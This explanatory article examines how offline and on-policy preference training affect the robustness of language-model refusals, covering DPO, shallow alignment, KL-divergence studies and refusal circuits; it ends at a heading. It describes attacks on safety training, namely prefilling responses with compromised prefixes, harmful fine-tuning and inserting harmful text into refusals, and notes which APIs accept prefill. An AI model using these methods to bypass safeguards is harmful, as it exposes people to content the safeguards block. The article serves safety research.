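# On-policy and offline preference data, and how well learned refusals hold up

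## What are offline and on-policy preference data, and how is a refusal tested?

Language models learn most of what they know from very large bodies of text, some of which is dangerous. Before release, developers train a model further so that it refuses certain requests, such as a request for help with fraud or with a weapon. They can use offline data, a fixed collection of good and bad answers that people or other models wrote beforehand, or on-policy data, which consists of answers the model itself writes during training. Either method may produce a model that declines politely in everyday use. Harder tests of a refusal include writing the opening of a harmful answer and having the model continue it, or training the model again on new examples until the refusals wear off. Whether on-policy data makes refusals hold up better under such tests is an open question.

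### Tokens, policies and preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, appends it and repeats. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers call the resulting distribution over responses the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, write it as

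$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,\,a_{1:t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the response, $a_t$ its $t$-th token and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A refusal is simply one response among the many to which the policy gives some probability. Teaching a model to refuse means moving probability from the answers that help with a harmful request to the answers that decline.

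After the initial training on general text, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more likely. SFT data contains only good answers, while a preference pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one labeled as preferred (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). For a harmful request, the chosen response is normally a refusal and the rejected one complies.

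The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers sample two answers per prompt from the SFT model, and people pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They fit it by modelling the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under this formula, the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead is preferred about 73 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT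 model, called the reference model. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy could shift to answers on which the reward model is inaccurate, or produce only a few answers that score well.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

A reward model is hard to train well, and a poor one can spoil the policy that depends on it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without one. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward function, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is the reference policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference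 between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What is left is a loss made entirely of probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses. Divide the policy's probability for a response by the reference model's probability for the same response, and take the natural logarithm: the result is the log-ratio, $h_w$ for the chosen response and $h_l$ for the rejected one. The loss for one pair is then

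$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\big),$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs.

For example, a preference pair for a harmful request might have a refusal as the chosen response and a compliant answer as the rejected one, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is about 0.69. After some training, the log-ratio might be +2 for the refusal and −3 for the compliant answer. The policy then gives the refusal about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the compliant answer about a twentieth. The margin inside the brackets is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

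The size of the next update depends on the same margin. The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$ and by a weight of σ(−0.5), about 0.38. The weight was 0.5 before training began. It would be 0.62 for a pair that the policy ordered wrongly, with a margin of −0.5, so the pairs that the model still gets wrong get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

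The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can be low even when the refusal has become less likely than it was in the reference model. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the refusal and −6 for the rejected response give the same margin as +2 and −3. Yan and colleagues note that DPO training tends to lower the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, a known oddity of the method. They reproduced this in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it, and the two unseen responses gained what the others lost. A low DPO loss on refusal data is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses, and testing for refusal requires sampling the model's answers and reading them.

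### Who writes the responses, who labels them, and how often

The DPO loss does not specify where the two responses came from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this as an advantage, since developers can train on responses that another model generated. The paper also notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss brings a higher expected reward. Because the loss leaves the source open, developers have obtained responses in a range of ways.

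| Arrangement | Who writes the responses | Who labels them | How often new responses arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline pairs | People or another model | People or a model, in advance | Never |
| Self-generated pairs | The model itself, before training starts | People, a reward model or another judge, once | Never |
| Iterative DPO | The latest model, at the start of each round | A judge, in every round | Every round |
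| Online DPO | The current model | Usually a reward model | Every step |
| PPO and GRPO | The current model | A reward model or an automatic check, which scores single responses | Every batch |

Offline data, in the strict sense, is any set of responses that developers fix before training and never refresh. This includes self-generated data, which deserves its own row because the model being trained wrote it. Self-generated data is on-policy at the first training step, but it drifts off-policy as updates change what the model would write. The outline of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues give belongs in this row because it begins by sampling both responses from the reference model. They add that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets, most of which contain another model's answers. When the model behind a dataset is unavailable, they first train the reference model on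 the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch.

Iterative DPO updates the preference data in rounds. In the notation of *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the sampling policy at round $t$ is the model from round $t-1$. A judge labels the new responses, and DPO trains on the new pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes such methods as only partially online, because the data arrives in batches after each model update and may mix new responses with old ones. Over a long round, the data therefore becomes more off-policy as training moves the model away from the one that generated the responses.

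Online DPO shortens the round to a single step. In the procedure that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the current model generates several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The DPO loss then updates the weights, and the next step starts with new responses. Online DPO therefore uses a reward model, which standard DPO does not, but only to label the preference pairs.

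Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), two reinforcement-learning algorithms, also sample from the current model, but they do not use pairs. They raise or lower the probability of each response according to how its score compares with an expected score. PPO estimates the expected score with an additional trained component, the value function, while GRPO computes it from the other responses to the same prompt.

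"On-policy" describes only who wrote a response. A person, a reward model or a safety classifier can label it, and a model trained on bad labels will learn the wrong behaviour even if it wrote the responses itself. The term can also be unclear about whether the model wrote both responses in a pair or only one. Yan and colleagues reserve "on-policy DPO" for pairs in which the policy wrote both. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analyse a simplified online setting where the chosen responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current model. They show that this setting essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A safety dataset that pairs hand-written refusals with the model's own harmful answers has this form. Anyone who reports that on-policy data helped should therefore say which responses in each pair the model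 wrote.

On-policy data has a decent record of improving general answer quality. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) cites several benchmarks on which iterative DPO beat ordinary DPO. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to DPO's gradients, which cause problems when the probability of a rejected response nears zero. A rejected response that the model itself wrote starts with a higher probability, so it takes longer to reach that point. Pan and colleagues caution that relying heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable and significantly reduce performance. These findings concern tasks such as mathematics and instruction following. Benchmarks of helpful answers don't test the model against people trying to break it, so the results are only weak evidence about refusals.

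### Where the response starts

The source of the data and the point where generation starts are separate choices, though people often confuse them. Training can begin each response from the bare prompt or from a compromised prefix, which is the opening of a response or chain of reasoning that already goes along with a harmful request. Either source can be combined with either starting point, which gives four kinds of training data. The examples below all concern a request for a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into handing over a password.

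| | Generation starts from the bare prompt | Generation starts from a compromised prefix |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline responses** | A person writes a refusal and pairs it with a compliant answer from another model. | A person writes an example that begins as the phishing email, breaks off after two sentences and declines. |
| **On-policy responses** | The current model answers the request eight times. A judge picks a refusal as chosen and a compliant answer as rejected. | The trainers insert the first two sentences of the email. The current model continues eight times, and a judge prefers the continuations that stop. |

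In the lower right cell, only the continuation is on-policy. The prefix usually comes from another source, because a model that already refuses would seldom write it.

The product formula for the policy shows why this second choice might matter more than the first. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 999 times in 1,000, but completes a harmful answer 95 times in 100 once it has begun. Someone who just asks gets a harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts, but someone who supplies the start of a harmful answer gets the rest 95 times in 100. Safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens, which researchers call shallow alignment, would produce this pattern.

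If the same model generates its own training data from bare prompts, with eight responses per prompt, the chance that at least one of the eight starts harmfully is about 0.8 percent. Nearly every batch would consist of eight refusals, so the model would get almost no training data at the point where it is weak. The data would be fully on-policy but would still lack coverage of the responses and partial responses that matter at test time. An experiment that compares on-policy training with prefixes to offline training without them therefore cannot show which of the two changes caused a difference in results. A fair comparison changes only the row or only the column of the table.

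### The prefilling test

Prefilling is an ordinary feature of language-model software. *Prefix Use Cases*, a guide from the French AI company Mistral, defines a prefix as text that a programmer places at the start of the model's response for the model to continue. Programmers use prefixes, for example, to make a model answer in French or stay in a role.

In the prefilling test, researchers take a set of harmful requests, place a compromised prefix after each one, let the model continue, and have a judge decide whether the result is harmful. When they compare two ways of training, they keep the requests, prefixes, prefix lengths, sampling settings and judge the same, so that only the model differs. For a baseline, they run the same requests without a prefix. The judge has to assess what the model added, because if it treats the prefix as part of the answer, it may mark a response as harmful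 even though the model stopped and declined.

Who can prefill a model depends on how people access it. If its weights are open, anyone can download and run it, and nobody can prevent them from prefilling it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that all such models, "whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens". The turns of a conversation are formatting inside that sequence, so whoever runs the model controls them. The library has a built-in option for prefilling, which *Chat templates* recommends for harmless purposes such as starting an answer in a data format.

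Commercial interfaces differ in whether they allow prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* offers it as a trial feature, with the V4 Pro model in the example, and according to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the user can also supply the beginning of the model's chain of reasoning. Huawei Cloud, in documentation updated in August 2026, supports prefix completion for a DeepSeek model that it hosts. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended the technique, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the example. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5 return an error when a request ends with a started answer, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models still accept one. Developers who want a text continued should now quote it in the user's message, so the model begins its own turn from the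 first token. A reply in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, states that OpenAI does not allow prefilling, but this is weaker evidence than an official policy.

An interface that rejects prefixes blocks the prefilling attack for outsiders but doesn't change the model's weights. The model may still finish a harmful answer if it happens to start one, and its developer can check for this by running the prefilling test internally.

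### Harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is any later training that weakens a model's refusals, whether or not anyone intended it to. Unlike prefilling, it changes the model's weights. An attacker may deliberately train a model on harmful answers, or a company may adapt a model to its own documents and unintentionally remove some of the refusals.

To measure resistance, researchers take models that differ only in their safety training and train each further on the same examples for the same number of steps. They then give every model harmful requests that did not appear in that further training and compare its answers with those it gave before. Researchers should report both the final rate of harmful answers and the change. If the rate rises from 2 to 30 percent in one model and from 15 to 32 percent in another, the first had the larger rise but still ends up marginally safer. Researchers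 should also check that the models learned from the new examples. A model that learned nothing from them will keep its refusals, but this might only mean that the training was too weak to test them.

### Attack success, safety scores and over-refusal

Researchers usually report the results of both tests as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model gives a harmful answer. A lower ASR is safer. Some researchers report a safety score, where higher is safer. This score can be the share of prompts with a safe answer, which is 100 percent minus the ASR if the judge has only two verdicts, or an average grade on a scale. Scores from different scales can't be converted into one another.

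The test result depends on the judge, which may be a person, a trained classifier, another language model or a simple search for stock phrases of refusal. The phrase search takes little compute, but it counts an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal, and it misses refusals in unusual words. A judge with only two verdicts will normally count garbled text as safe, and rough fine-tuning can leave a model producing such text. The number of prompts matters too. With 100 prompts, an ASR of 10 percent has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a rival method that scores 5 percent on a test of that size is not clearly better.

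A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so an ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. Researchers measure this by counting how often the model refuses prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Suppose one training method produces a model with an ASR of 2 percent that refuses 40 percent of these harmless prompts, while another produces a model with an ASR of 6 percent that refuses 3 percent. Many developers would pick the second model, even though it would rank lower on ASR alone. The prefilling test also needs an over-refusal rate, measured on harmless answers that someone has started for the model, because a model that has learned to break off partway through a response may also do so in a harmless one, such as a recipe.

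## Why do learned refusals often depend on the first few words?

In shallow alignment, safety training mainly changes how responses begin. This can make harmful answers very rare even if the model would readily finish one that had already been started. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named the pattern in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and measured it in two families of open models. They credit a few other groups with noticing similar token-by-token patterns, but later researchers mostly trace the idea to their paper.

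They illustrate it with an extreme case. Write $h$ for a harmful answer and $h_1$ for its first token. Training could reduce $\pi(h_1\mid x)$ to 0 and leave $\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$, the probability of the rest, at 1. The probability of the full answer is the product of the two, which is 0, so the model never gives this answer when asked, but it always completes it if someone supplies the first token.

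### Comparing an aligned model with its base model

To see how close real models come to this extreme, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, at about seven billion parameters, with the base models underneath them, which had no safety training. They took the 330 harmful instructions in a safety benchmark called HEx-PHI and collected harmful answers to them from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model whose refusals no longer worked. The chat model and the base model then read each answer one token at a time. At position $k$, both had read the same instruction and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and the researchers compared what each predicted next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

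$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(k)=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two predictions match and grows as they part.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. At the first position, the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 99 percent and the base model gives it 30 percent. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.70), or about 1.14. Now suppose that twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the aligned model gives the refusal token 5 percent and the base model gives it 3 percent. The divergence there is about 0.006.

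In both model families, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Deep in a harmful answer, the chat models predicted the next token much as the base models did. Qi and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning changes these opening tokens the most.

Llama 2's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent. Starting the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama 2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. Ordinary text rarely follows a refusal with help, so a base model can already complete one, and safety training only has to supply the opening.

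The results of the prefilling test agreed with the divergence curve. When the answer from Llama 2's chat model was made to start with five tokens of a harmful response, attacks succeeded 42.1 percent of the time. With forty tokens, they succeeded 57.0 percent of the time, so most of the drop in refusals came within the first five. But even with forty, the model gave no harmful answer in 43 percent of cases, which suggests that its refusals did not depend entirely on the first few tokens.

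### What a 99 percent refusal rate can hide

A model might open with a refusal to 99 percent of harmful requests but switch to refusing after only 5 percent of compliant openings. If it always continues the refusals it starts, it answers harmfully in about 1 percent of ordinary cases and 95 percent of cases where its response is prefilled with a compliant opening.

Developers could improve this model's openings or its chance of turning back. If they raise the share of refusing openings to 99.9 percent, the rate of harmful answers to ordinary prompts falls to about 0.1 percent, but the prefilled rate stays at 95 percent. If they instead raise the chance of turning back from 5 to 50 percent, the ordinary rate falls only to 0.5 percent, but the prefilled rate drops to 50 percent. On a benchmark of 330 ordinary prompts, that second change would remove one or two of about three harmful answers,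 a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who runs only ordinary tests would therefore work on the openings and have no way of noticing that the model rarely turns back.

### What later measurements confirmed and revised

Newer models show the same basic curve. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that divergence on Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 early in the response to about 0.5 late in the response. *SafeCOMM* (2025) reports a similarly fast fall in three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data, though that fine-tuning had already weakened their safety.

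The height of the curve is hard to interpret because KL divergence responds to any difference between two models, including style. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that still had a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. To test whether these leftover differences matter, they ran the base model beside the aligned model as it wrote and penalised the tokens that the base model favoured. The ASR in a prefilling test with four-token prefixes fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, with little change on most benchmarks of general ability. The aligned model's late predictions apparently still leaned away from harmful text, but too weakly to change what it wrote.

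*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes something similar in the model's internal activity. The activity at the tokens of a harmful answer was a poor signal of harm. But when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, the activity at those tokens made harmful and harmless content easy to tell apart, and easier the further the answer had gone. A model with a shallow refusal may therefore still detect that its answer is harmful, yet keep generating it.

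Training on ordinary fixed pairs can also affect later tokens more than the 2024 work suggested. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the standard DPO loss, which other researchers have modified for safety. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, introduced the harder ones gradually and replaced the reference model with the current policy between stages. Across three models, the average ASR over five attacks, including prefilling, was 16.5 percentage points lower than with standard DPO. They report that the effect on the model's predictions extended past the first few tokens. The method did not require new samples from the policy or recovery examples, which start harmfully and then refuse.

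*ShallowDefend* (2026) still lets a few tokens decide the outcome but changes where they appear. Its model writes an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, and then its answer. The divergence caused by training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

### Why late tokens get small updates

It is still odd that training on whole refusals mostly changes their openings. Bach and colleagues suggested that late tokens have weaker gradients because they depend on long contexts, whereas early tokens influence everything after them. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a more exact argument based on what they call autoregressive consistency, meaning that once a response is under way, the base model predicts the rest of it with near certainty. Formally, they assume that after some position $t_c$ the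 base model gives every next token in the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ small, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer.

A model computes a raw score for each token, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$. The first token of a refusal, at a probability of 0.3, has a slope of 0.7. A late token at 0.99 has a slope of 0.01, so the same training example pushes on it 70 times less. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the whole prediction at a late position,

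$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\big\|<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\qquad\text{for } t>t_c,$$

where $C$ limits how fast the logits can change with the model's weights.

The SFT gradient sums the gradients of each token's log-probability, and by the bound above, each late token's term is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$. The DPO gradient contains the same kind of term for every token of both responses, so DPO also trains on the later parts of harmful answers. But if the base model predicts those parts with near certainty, their terms are also small.

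After one update, the late probabilities have barely moved, so the model is still nearly as confident as the base model, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$. Lyu and colleagues repeat this reasoning for each further update and conclude that the late predictions are still close to the base model's at the end of training. If someone then supplies a harmful prefix, the model continues it much as it would have before safety training.

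The proof requires the slopes of the logits, the curvature of the late predictions and the size of the loss gradient to stay below fixed limits. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds on the early tokens. The proof also requires the learning rate to stay below a cap that shrinks as the number of updates grows, which limits how far the model can move in total. A long run could exceed this cap. That might help explain why Kumar and colleagues got deeper changes from DPO, since each new reference model lets the policy move further from where it began, but nobody has tested this connection.

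The assumption of near certainty is the weakest part of the argument. Lyu and colleagues checked it on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but then settled at around 0.5. They treat this as support for a soft version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible. But an average probability of 0.5 means an average slope of 0.5, half that of a wholly unexpected token, and a response contains many more late tokens than early ones. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound above is just $C$, which holds for a token of any probability. The argument gives a good reason to expect a weaker push from each late token, but it doesn't establish that the late pushes are small in total.

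Some experimental evidence supports this. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model further on ordinary refusals, prefilling still succeeded in 75 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the length of the prefix. They counted a success if the next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase, which probably overstates the rate. They also found that inserting harmful text partway through a refusal could make the model comply again in more than three-quarters of cases.

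### Would sampling from the current model change this?

Lyu and colleagues prove their result for SFT and DPO only. The part about single tokens should also apply to on-policy training, because it depends on how confidently the model predicts a token, regardless of who wrote it, and a model tends to predict its own samples confidently. The reward may also fail to direct the update to particular tokens. According to *S2T-RLHF* (2026), when a response gets one score at its end and the value estimates are small compared with that score, the update pushes most of the response's tokens in the same direction. Extending the full theorem to on-policy training would take more work, because the data changes during training and a large score can outweigh a small slope.

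Qi and colleagues also expect refusals to be shallow because training rarely covers what should follow a harmful opening. In SFT, people write the examples, and nobody naturally writes a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In RLHF, a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalized for what it would write after a harmful opening. They mention a link to exploration in reinforcement learning, the problem of getting a model to try things it would rarely do, but leave it to future work.

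The 99 percent example shows how strong this effect could be. In a simple model, each response involves up to two choices, each controlled by its own logit. The model opens with a refusal with probability $q$, and if it doesn't, it turns back with probability $r$. A safe answer earns 1 and a harmful one 0, so the expected reward is $q+(1-q)r$. The slope of this reward is $q(1-q)(1-r)$ with respect to the opening logit and $(1-q)\,r(1-r)$ with respect to the logit for turning back. With $q=0.99$ and $r=0.05$, these are about 0.0094 and 0.0005, so the training signal is about 20 times stronger for the opening, even though the opening is already good. Earlier in training, with $q=0.3$, the slopes are about 0.20 and 0.03, so the model gets some practice at turning back, but it loses most of that practice as its openings improve. If every response instead starts from a compromised prefix, the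 factor $1-q$ disappears and the slope for turning back is about 0.05, a hundred times its value from the bare prompt at $q=0.99$.

This toy model is very simplified, and at least one measurement of reward-based training doesn't match it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models with rewards that a program can check. The trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety data, but very low on general data. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to produce a shallow refusal. But the method also relies on the model's reasoning about safety, and we can't tell from the curve how much of the effect comes from that reasoning and how much from sampling.

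### How the training method changes refusal inside the model

Divergence curves compare only models' outputs. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined how models compute a refusal internally. They trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT; reasoning-augmented SFT, whose examples include a chain of reasoning before the safety decision; and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which learns from preference pairs, as DPO does, but needs no reference model.

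Each cell below shows two percentages. The left one is the ASR on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that covers several types of attack. The right one is the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Base | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
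| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest ASR on all three models, but this may be partly because it was trained on different data. The two kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset called BeaverTails. ORPO needs preference pairs, so Nguyen and colleagues gave it 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails.

They first measured a refusal direction at each layer, which is the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. All three training methods produced directions that differed from the base model's and from one another. In every model, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest partway through the network after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually from layer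 to layer after reasoning-augmented SFT.

They then used activation patching to look for the refusal circuit, the components that produce the refusal. They ran each model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the balance shifted between refusing and complying. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. In Llama after SFT, the largest effect came from a single attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch). After reasoning-augmented SFT, it came from one MLP block that promoted refusal (+0.90), and after ORPO the effect was spread across several MLP blocks. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly after both SFT and ORPO. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effect under all three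 methods, so the circuit depends on the model's architecture as well as its training.

Some of these details are unreliable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the rankings of components in Gemma after ORPO correlated at only 0.39 across samples. Two runs of the same unchanged Gemma model produced different verdicts on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The contrast between reasoning-augmented SFT and the other methods is more reliable, because it appears in the refusal directions of all three models.

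A refusal that many components share can still fail after a compliant opening, because it can involve many layers of the network without extending past the first few words of the response. Nguyen and colleagues ran no prefilling test, so their circuits can't be matched to the divergence curves. All three of their methods use fixed data. They left out online methods on the grounds that data and rewards that change during training would confound a comparison of objectives, so they didn't test whether a model that learns from its own current samples would form a different refusal circuit.

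## What does theory say about sampling from the current model?

Online RLHF and offline DPO can start from the same preference pairs, and both optimize the same trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model, so in theory they should reach the same policy. In early comparisons, online training usually did better, and in 2024 several groups tried to explain why. Their explanations concern general answer quality, so it takes some extra work to apply them to refusals and more to apply them to prefilled answers.

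### Global and partial coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap through coverage, which they define as a limit on a ratio of probabilities. They treat a complete response as a single choice and score a policy by

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r^*(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

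where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $r^*$ is the true human reward, which stays within fixed limits. Global coverage holds if some finite number $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy. "Every policy" includes one that always writes the same response, so the reference model must give each possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Partial coverage sets the same kind of limit, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, so any response it never writes is also missing from the data.

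The table below applies their counterexample to a harmful request with three possible responses. People prefer the refusal to the plain harmful answer four times out of five, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | In the data? | Reference model | Best policy | A policy DPO may return | Another policy with the same DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | Yes | 50% | 80% | 72% | 8% |
| Plain harmful answer | Yes | 50% | 20% | 18% | 2% |
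| Harmful answer in verse | No | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

In each of the last three columns, the refusal is four times as likely as the plain harmful answer, so the DPO loss is the same for all three. Song and colleagues assume more than this loss guarantees, namely that $\beta$ times the log-ratio nearly equals the true reward on the responses in the data. This assumption rules out the last column but permits the one before it, where the error is only about 0.1 for each response. The policy in that column gives 10 percent of its probability to a response that the reference model never writes, so its KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity.

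DPO can return an arbitrarily bad policy in this sense, though the infinity comes from the penalty, not the reward. A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the penalty would be finite. The practical danger is that DPO may make the third response more likely even though the preference pairs contain no information about it.

Online RLHF calculates its KL penalty by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the current policy. If the policy started answering in verse 10 percent of the time, those answers would appear in the samples and incur a very large penalty. DPO evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset, so it would never detect the change.

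If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy can move only a limited distance from the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its objective value is at least $-R'$. The RLHF policy maximises the same objective, so its value must be at least as high, but it can be at most $R'-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. Its KL divergence is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$, and the reference model needs to cover only the policies within that limit. Song and colleagues show that RLHF's shortfall from the best $J$ is then at most proportional to the partial-coverage constant times the square root of the reward error. DPO's bound has the same form but uses $C_{\text{glo}}$, which is at least as large as the partial-coverage constant and may be much larger. The result for RLHF depends on bounded scores, since a reward model that gave verse an unlimited score would ruin RLHF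 as well. Developers commonly keep rewards bounded by clipping or normalising them.

These bounds are too loose to predict the size of the gap in practice. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least $10^{30}$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF's limit allows a KL divergence of 20, enough for a policy to always write a response that the reference model would write once in about 500 million attempts. The theorems also compare DPO only with RLHF, and Song and colleagues leave methods that label new online responses, such as online DPO, to future work.

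Song and colleagues tested whether online samples help when nobody labels them. Their Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) applies the DPO loss to offline pairs and estimates the KL penalty from the current model's own samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. PPO still had a higher win rate, and they accept that coverage may not explain all of its advantage. HyPO's online samples keep the policy close to the reference model, which is useful when the reference model behaves well, but they can't teach the policy to refuse requests that the reference model complies with.

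A model can also learn about responses missing from its training data, because similar responses share features. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 numbers each, with preference pairs drawn from only 50 of them. Both DPO and an online method made the best response more likely, although it was not among those 50. When they treated 500 responses as unrelated, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half regardless of quality. This matters when likelihood displacement lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, because other responses must then become more likely. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from a simpler simulation. DPO and PPO made similar updates when the data came from the model's own distribution, but DPO's updates were badly skewed when the data covered all responses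 evenly.

### What the 2024 experiments added

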